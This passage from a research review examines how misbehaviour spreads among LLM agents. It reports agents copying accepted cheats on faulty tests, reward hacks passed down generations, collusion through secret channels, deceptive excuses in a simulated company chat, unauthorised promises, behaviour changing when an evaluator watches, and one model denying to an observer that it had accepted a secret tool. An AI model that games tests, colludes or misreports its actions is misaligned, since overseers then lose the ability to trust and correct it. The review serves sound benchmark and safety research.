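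The whole increase in cheating seems to come from one sentence in the team instructions, not teamwork itself. The sentence said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents that read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68. Comparisons between single agents and groups can easily go wrong like this, because the group version of a prompt usually has to explain something extra.

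In later rounds, 94 per cent of agents with an accepted cheat in their record cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those with only honest work in it. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and a team is more likely to have a cheat in its record if it is working on one of those. Vaid avoided this bias in other experiments by planting the record. The table shows how often agents cheated when it contained different numbers of accepted cheats:

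| Base model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One planted cheat roughly doubled Luna's rate of cheating, whereas results from the live teams suggested a rise of more than twentyfold. A doubling is still a very large effect, and the proportional increase was larger in the other two models.

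Planting the record also simplifies the statistics. A live team counts as only one observation, but agents that read the same fixed record and never interact can be counted separately. They do share a small set of problems, though. Most of Vaid's conditions had 84 agents, six on each of 14 problems.

### Approval or a working method

An accepted cheat might spread because the label signals permission, or because the code shows agents how to pass a test that they couldn't pass honestly. Vaid expected permission to matter most and tested this by changing one detail of the record at a time:

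| Change to a record with an accepted cheat | Cheated without the change | Cheated with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the sentence about how code is accepted | 96% | 81% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Add a note that the test is known to be faulty | 95% | 81% |
| Add a note from an honest agent that aborted | 96% | 93% |

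Permission clearly matters, but seeing the method seems to matter more. In an experiment that removed both the labels and the sentence, 54 of 84 agents (64 per cent) still cheated after seeing the cheat. With an empty record and no sentence, 6 per cent cheated. Seeing working code would then account for the rise from 6 to 64 per cent and approval for the rise from 64 to 96, but this split is rough because the figures come from different experiments.

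Rejecting a cheat is therefore weak protection if other agents can still read it. Most agents copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. When Vaid had an AI reviewer read the code instead of labelling it automatically, the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated. Vaid did not test deleting rejected cheats from the record, which is the obvious next experiment.

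Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one. In the DeepMind swarm, the grader had already accepted the false proofs when the objectors spoke up.

The same one-change method works outside programming. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to recommend suppliers under an environmental rule, then added one signal at a time, such as news that another agent had been fined or had escaped an audit. News about peers and information about weak enforcement both caused large drops in compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated only the requirement, but did so just 34 per cent of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine small. This resembles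 the DeepMind agent's reasoning about a bluff.

### One cheat among 256 agents

To test whether cheating can spread from one agent through a large group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent had six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The other 191 agents were live, and saw their neighbours' code from the previous round without labels.

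On the first of two problems, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was only 12 per cent. Each share is based on 764 agents in four networks, so it reflects only four independent observations.

Over the whole experiment, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But the planted cheat can't have started most of the cheating, because it had only six neighbours and 11 per cent of 191 is about 21 agents per network. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although there was no cheat to copy, so honest failures alone could explain the first wave. Networks whose planted agents were all honest would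 have shown how much of the later rise honest failures also explain, much as a neutral condition does in a test of selection.

### Whether the cheating lasts

For a long-term benchmark, it matters whether agents keep cheating once the bad example is gone. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record was empty. Most of the first group had presumably cheated on the first problem too, so they may have been following their own example more than their teammate's.

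When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 7 percentage points (39 versus 32 per cent). With 168 agents per condition, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 17 points, so the notes may have had no effect on cheating or may have increased it moderately.

On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The number closely matches four networks of 191 live agents, counted once in each of four rounds. The result shows that a planted cheat may not spread at all on some problems, and that a benchmark with only one or two problems could miss the effect or greatly overstate it. It is not further evidence that cheating fades, because each agent worked on only one problem.

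These results suggest that the spread of cheating between generations depends on what newcomers inherit. Suppose an accepted cheat raises the rate of cheating from 32 to 95 per cent, and notes carry over 7 of those 63 points to the next generation. If each later handover keeps the same fraction, less than one point of the increase is left after the second handover. In a population that passes on only notes, the rate would soon fall back to about 32 per cent. But if the accepted code stays in a library, every newcomer sees the original cheat, and the rate could return to 95 per cent each time, even if no agent remembers anything.

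Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, come closest to testing this over generations. They first trained a model with a flawed grader until it learned to exploit the flaws. An ordinary coding agent then read some of that model's programs as references before writing its own. A second agent read the first agent's programs, a third read the second's, and so on, so only the first agent saw the trained model's programs. Each agent passed on only programs that the flawed grader had accepted, whether or not they exploited its flaws.

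Suppose that a small share x of these programs are hacks. An agent that reads k of them has a chance of about kx of seeing one, and then writes a hack itself with probability θ₁. Without a hack in view, it writes an honest program that passes with probability u₀. The share of hacks in the next generation is therefore about Rx, where

R = kθ₁/u₀

Hacks spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 10 per cent, R is 1.25 on hard problems that agents solve 40 per cent of the time, but 0.63 on easier ones that they solve 80 per cent of the time. So even when agents are equally willing to cheat, hacks can spread or die out depending on how much honest work there is to crowd them out.

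The experiments broadly fit this. On the full set of tasks, honest programs diluted the hacks along the chain. On tasks that agents working alone solved at most half the time, hacks persisted with several models, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of hack became more common. The comments justifying it also became more frequent and more persuasive. Hu and colleagues estimate that R was above 1 when the programs included such comments, which suggests that better-justified versions spread more easily. Gemini may also tend to add justifications whenever it rewrites code, and only a neutral condition could separate the two explanations.

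Some ideas survive a handover because they include an instruction to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) selected versions of beliefs that spread well over several generations, then planted them in one agent's prompt. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to AI supremacy. In one set-up, agents meet briefly and then lose their context, but the beliefs persist because each agent writes them into files it will read later. Harmful beliefs spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in the prompt stopped nearly all of the spread. A cheat on a programming test doesn't include an instruction to pass it on, so it doesn't give an agent the same reason to mention it in its notes.

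### When agents don't copy

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But resistance varies with the model and the setting. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks 85 per cent of the time after reading ten examples of one kind, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Once GPT-5.5 had failed a problem and received the error messages, however, it hacked in up to 30 per cent of cases, which a test that allows only one attempt would have missed.

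*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest counter-evidence. Agents had to repair software that included an impossible test, and some of them read that a peer had edited the test file and had or had not been punished for it. None of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, followed the peer's example in any of 104 episodes. Each model had only two to seven episodes per condition, but Sol had 33 in total and never copied the peer, whereas Vaid found that seeing an accepted cheat made Sol more likely to cheat.

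Two differences could explain this. Zhang's agents read a sentence about what a peer had done, whereas Vaid's could read the code, which again suggests that access to a working method matters. Zhang also counted only edits to the protected test file as rule-breaking, so an agent that wrote code to single out the test inputs would have been missed. A forged message granting permission had more effect than the sentence about a peer, and led Sol to edit the file in two of seven episodes when Sol had a full set of tools.

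### Planting a defector

A planted event shows how far a violation spreads, but not how often one starts. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately. In 20 scenarios, agents took a prohibited action 0 to 5 per cent of the time on normal tasks, depending on the model, and 40 to 95 per cent of the time when they inherited a history with the violation already under way. Wu and colleagues stress that this does not demonstrate violations passing from agent to agent in a chain. Twenty scenarios are also too few to measure how often rare first violations occur, because seeing none is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent. Rare violations still matter in large populations. If one task in 10,000 produced a violation, 1,000 agents with 100 tasks each would produce about ten.

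The same design could test how defection spreads in the donor game. Newcomers read six strategies that the prompt presents as advice from the best-performing agents, much like an "accepted" label. An experimenter could replace one of the six with a stingy strategy and give it the highest score, the lowest score or no score. A control group would read six generous strategies. The stingy strategy should come from an earlier run, because agents in one of Vaid's experiments copied a cheat written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but copied one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

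With 84 newcomers per condition, each tested in six fixed situations, this would take about 2,350 calls and cost $16 at the price Vallinder and Hughes paid for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To test whether the stinginess lasts, the experimenter would have new agents read only the newcomers' strategies, and repeat this for several generations. A second version could also show every generation the original stingy strategy. If giving recovered in the first version and stayed low in the second, the shared record would be sustaining defection.

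## Whether the results carry over to deployed agents

Introducing a stingy strategy into the donor game can show what makes giving decline there, but not that giving would decline in the same way among deployed agents. Deployed agents read different prompts, work for particular people and rarely see their payoffs written out. Each of these differences could change the result, and researchers have tested several.

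### Wording, language and the size of the numbers

The format of a prompt can greatly change how often agents cooperate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every prompt described the same payoff-maximising player, in a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. With GPT-5.2, agents that read the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents that read the paragraph. Changing the format produced a gap of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Presenting the history of play differently mostly changed cooperation by less than 10 points.

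Such large effects are unusual. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* introduces SILICA, a test suite that covers 12 open-weight models. Changing only how information was presented affected behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of substance, such as a different group size or a shorter memory, did so in 56 of 111. But in one of the eight, merely swapping the order of two actions lowered a model's cooperation by 58 points, and an experimenter can't tell in advance which detail will matter for which model.

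Changing the story around a game may or may not change how agents behave. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a community project, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.8 tokens instead of 18.7, and o1-mini gave somewhat more but still tended to defect. They ran the new version only once. In the shared-resource experiments, several models that had failed with fish succeeded when the story was about household trash.

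Even the units used for payoffs can affect how agents behave. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves the best move unchanged, so game theory predicts no effect. Han, Huynh and colleagues tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), using 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000 and prompts in five languages. The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation across the multipliers.

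| Base model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 cooperated more as the payoff numbers grew, while Qwen3-235B cooperated slightly less. Payoffs below 1 had the largest effects. The donor game mostly avoids that range because agents start with 10 units, but a benchmark that pays in fractions of a cent would fall within it.

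The size of the payoffs also changed how the models responded to instructions. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction as intended, GPT's behaviour hardly changed, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so a "cooperative" suspect may be one who helps the police. That might explain the behaviour of Qwen and Grok, but not why Claude and Gemini reversed theirs when the payoffs were larger.

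The effect of payoff size also differed between languages, though translation may be partly responsible, since the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties and then ask agents to maximise a reward. In the public goods experiments of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation tended to start higher and fall more smoothly in English, while in Vietnamese it often dropped steeply in the first few rounds.

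Deployed agents also work through forms and menus that may suggest an answer. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models how much to take from a common pool or contribute to a public good, with a number already filled in. The models' choices tended toward that number in both games, but less when the prompt invited them to choose whatever number they preferred. The same model could follow the default under one wording and almost ignore it under another. Each model chose only once, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last over many rounds. In an earlier experiment with people, the effect faded once the default was removed.

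Experimenters can deal with much of this without extra runs by using several wordings. Suppose cooperation has a standard deviation of 10 points between wordings and another 10 between runs of the same wording. If experimenters estimate the average across wordings from twenty runs of one wording, the standard error is about 10 points, but it falls to about 3 if they run twenty wordings once each.

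Ye and colleagues also propose an audit card on which researchers state their claim, list the changes under which it should still hold, and decide beforehand what would count as holding. For a test of erosion, the claim should be about the direction of change over generations. No new prompt reversed that direction in the informal donor-game trials with GPT-4o. If further tests confirm this, trends will carry over to new wordings better than levels do.

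### Games the models have read about

The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game appear in many textbooks and papers, so agents may reproduce a result they have read about instead of responding to the game. SILICA checks for this with disguised versions of the games. One changes the story and the names of the actions, another also changes the numbers, and a third changes the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour is no longer advantageous. SILICA also asks the model separately whether it recognises the game.

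The clearest results come from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, though people often reject low offers anyway. In the altered version, a responder who rejects receives 40 points, so they should turn down anything less. When SILICA presented a fixed series of offers, the only model with reasoning training was also the only one that switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Two others moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction and three had no threshold. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models may well do better.

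SILICA also compared the models with people. Eight of 11 models matched human contributions in the first round of the public goods game, but none did by the end. This is a problem for a long-term benchmark, which depends on behaviour after the first round.

Matching the human average also wouldn't be enough to show that agents behave like people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of agents on networks cooperated about as much as groups of people, but the agents varied less than people did and followed different rules for responding to their neighbours. Two populations with the same average but different rules could react very differently when a defector joins.

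The donor game is less famous than the prisoner's dilemma, but Vallinder and Hughes published their study of it in December 2024, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the study's design and results. An experimenter could test for this by letting the recipient gain only half of what the donor gives up. Giving would then make the group poorer, and agents that respond to the payoffs should stop giving. One generation of this version needs 156 calls and would cost about $1 at the price Vallinder and Hughes paid for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

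### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that believes it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) looked for signs of this belief in a simulated company chat where five agents assign tasks. Two of the agents represent employees who privately want to avoid a colleague who has harassed them. The agents' prompts forbid them to reveal private matters, but other agents keep asking for reasons, which tempts these two to invent some.

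In runs with seven open-weight models, 90 of the 350 agents (26 per cent) wrote in their reasoning that the situation seemed constructed. Most of the 90 ran on two DeepSeek models. Among the agents of the two employees, 41 voiced this suspicion, and 83 per cent of them gave false or misleading reasons, compared with 74 per cent of the others. Because the suspicious group was so small, the experiment rules out a large effect of suspicion on deception but not a modest one.

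Evidence in the other direction comes from single agents that control simulated robots. In *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected it was being evaluated and in 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, tests understate the risk. But the same gap could appear if the model became suspicious mainly when the danger was obvious.

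In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) avoided this problem by themselves adding a sentence about an evaluator. Before playing Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game, their agents could accept a private channel to one other player or private strategic hints. Some offers described the tool as unfair, while others used neutral wording. The table shows how often agents accepted, out of 50 offers per cell.

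| Base model and offer | No evaluator mentioned | Evaluator can see the decision | Evaluator cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unfair hints | 68% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, unfair hints | 28% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5, unfair channel | 100% | 20% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, neutral channel | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, neutral channel | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Observation can change behaviour, but the effect differs between models. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted fewer unfair hints only when the evaluator could see its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 refused them when the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that couldn't see anything. The figures for Claude Opus 5 are less certain than they would normally be with 50 offers, because its answers varied greatly between the five versions of the prompt.

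A more realistic simulation wouldn't fully solve the problem, because agents can also mistake the real world for a test. Taraz and colleagues cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents acted on the real internet while repeatedly reasoning that they might be in a simulation.

A donor game is so obviously artificial that an experimenter can hardly hide that it is a test. The experimenter can still measure how much being observed affects the agents by adding the same sentence about an evaluator to half the runs. If the sentence changes how much agents give but not the trend over generations, the finding that giving erodes still holds.

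### Agents that do what the prompt asks

The donor game's prompt tells agents to maximise their own holdings, and the prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how longer recall erodes cooperation, tells them to "maximize your total payoff in the long run". Agents given such prompts may defect because they are following instructions, not because the model itself tends to defect.

Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival to test its effect. GPT-4.1 then accepted the unfair hints 14 per cent of the time instead of always, but still accepted every offer of the private channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24 per cent for the hints and 68 per cent for the channel. None of the eight open-weight models changed its answers. The instruction therefore makes some models more likely to accept such offers, but many accept them without it.

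Agents can also take on a partisan goal that nobody gave them. In the company chat, the employees asked their agents only to handle the assignments. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 inferred from private messages that they should keep their employee away from the colleague, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. Explicitly telling one of the two agents which task to get did not clearly change the rate of deception.

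Real users ask assistants to look after their interests, so a selfish instruction is a reasonable condition to test, but it shouldn't be the only one. A benchmark that runs each model with a selfish, a neutral and a cooperative goal can measure how much selfishness there can be in a population before cooperation declines, much as Willis and colleagues do by varying the share of Selfish strategies.

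### Mixed populations, updates and people

Deployed populations mix models and change at irregular times. Averaging the models' separate scores won't predict how a mixture behaves. Han and colleagues found that six of the ten pairs of models reacted to payoff size in broadly opposite ways, so the average described none of them. The mixed simulated town and the collective-risk games with mixed groups point to the same difficulty.

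Irregular updates are easier to imitate. Instead of replacing six of the 12 agents at once, the program could replace one agent at a time after a random number of rounds. It could also introduce a new base model halfway through a run, as happens when a company releases a new model. Neither change would add calls per decision.

People are harder to include in a benchmark, and the donor game has no one who can overrule an agent. In the company chat, 31 of 180 agents promised a colleague's agent a favour, such as reviewing the colleague's work, and no employee had authorised any of these promises. An employee who found out could withdraw the offer, which might stop a harmful arrangement or break up a useful one.

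Human oversight also depends on what people can see. Zeng and Rudzicz asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had accepted it. When the observer could see only the agent's report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time, while Claude Opus 5 never did. A benchmark with simulated supervisors should therefore compare supervisors who read the logs with supervisors who see only the agents' reports.

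### Rankings that age

Scores go out of date because a company's newer models don't necessarily behave like its older ones. In the collusion experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every openly unfair offer and GPT-4.1 accepted every one. Newer models from the same companies showed nearly the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel every time when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it 6 per cent of the time.

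The procedure can remain useful after the ranking is out of date if testers repeat it for every release. They need something fixed to compare against, because companies withdraw old models. Strategies stored as code suit this purpose well, since they will play the same way in five years. Testers could run each new model alongside the same stored strategies and compare its results with those of its predecessors.

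### When cooperation is collusion

Generosity benefits everybody in the donor game because the game has no outsiders. In a market, sellers who cooperate to keep prices high harm their customers, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. Collusion audits therefore measure how a group's cooperation affects everyone else.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits teams of agents that share a task, such as scheduling meetings, dividing up software work or transferring hospital patients. An agent's regret is the reward it missed by not choosing its best action, given what the others did. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of outsiders minus the average regret of its members. A language model separately rates the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

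Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public one. When the pair was not told to collude, its advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the rating of the messages rose by at least one point in only two. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, each measure rose in 15 models. If the channel had no effect, and rises and falls were equally likely, 15 or more rises would occur only about one time in 100, but 11 or more would occur about one time in three. The count of 11 alone is therefore weak evidence of spontaneous collusion.

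Agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned to collude and then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Other pairs gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. An audit that checked only messages or only actions would therefore miss some cases. Nakamura and colleagues' audit also covers single decisions, not long interactions. In addition, a secret channel gives the pair more opportunity to communicate as well as secrecy.

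Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments separate willingness to collude from its effects. Ten of the 12 models accepted both openly unfair tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused them but often accepted the same tools under neutral wording. Qwen accepted tools that were openly available to all players, but Claude refused even those.

In games between small open-weight models, alliances with a secret channel cut the rate at which members challenged other players' claims from 98 per cent to 31 per cent and tripled members' average score to about 32 points per game. About three quarters of their secret messages included a promise not to challenge each other. An evaluator who looked only at how partners treated each other would judge these agents very cooperative.

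A single cooperation score can't serve as a safety score because it doesn't show whom the cooperation harms. A variant of the donor game could measure this by adding a bystander who loses 3 units for every unit given. A gift of 10 would then leave the two agents 10 units better off between them and the bystander 30 units worse off. A model that gives generously in the ordinary game but stops in this variant is safer than one that gives generously in both, even though the two would score the same in the ordinary game.

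### Whether one score predicts another

Cooperation in one small game can be a poor guide even to cooperation in another. In the prisoner's dilemmas of Han and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B cooperated at similar rates, 37 to 45 per cent for Claude and 40 to 49 per cent for Qwen. But in the collective-risk games of Huynh and colleagues, groups running on Claude nearly always reached the target, while groups running on Qwen almost never did. The wording of the prompts may explain part of this difference.

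The same problem arises between two versions of one realistic task. In the company chat, 11 of 20 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol did not deceive anyone, while every Kimi K3 agent gave false or misleading reasons. In the second version, Taraz and colleagues gave one agent a ready-made excuse, an appointment it could easily have moved. GPT-5.6 Sol used the excuse in eight of ten runs and Kimi K3 in two. The second version also had stricter confidentiality instructions, which may explain part of the reversal.

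SILICA grades findings by how far its tests support them. After 9,115 runs, it graded the formation of conventions as robust, all other findings as exploratory, and none as transferable. Ye and colleagues demand the strongest checks when a simulation guides policy, and a decision to release a model deserves at least as much care. A poor score in a donor game is a good reason to investigate a model further, but approving a model takes more evidence than a good score.

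A laboratory or public institute could test the predictive value of the donor game by running it and a richer task, such as coding agents sharing one machine, on the same models and comparing the two rankings. With six models, the number in *CoopEval*, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 0.05 level, while 0.45 would be enough with 20 models. The comparison should cover changes over time as well as average scores, because a benchmark for erosion has to predict which groups will get worse.
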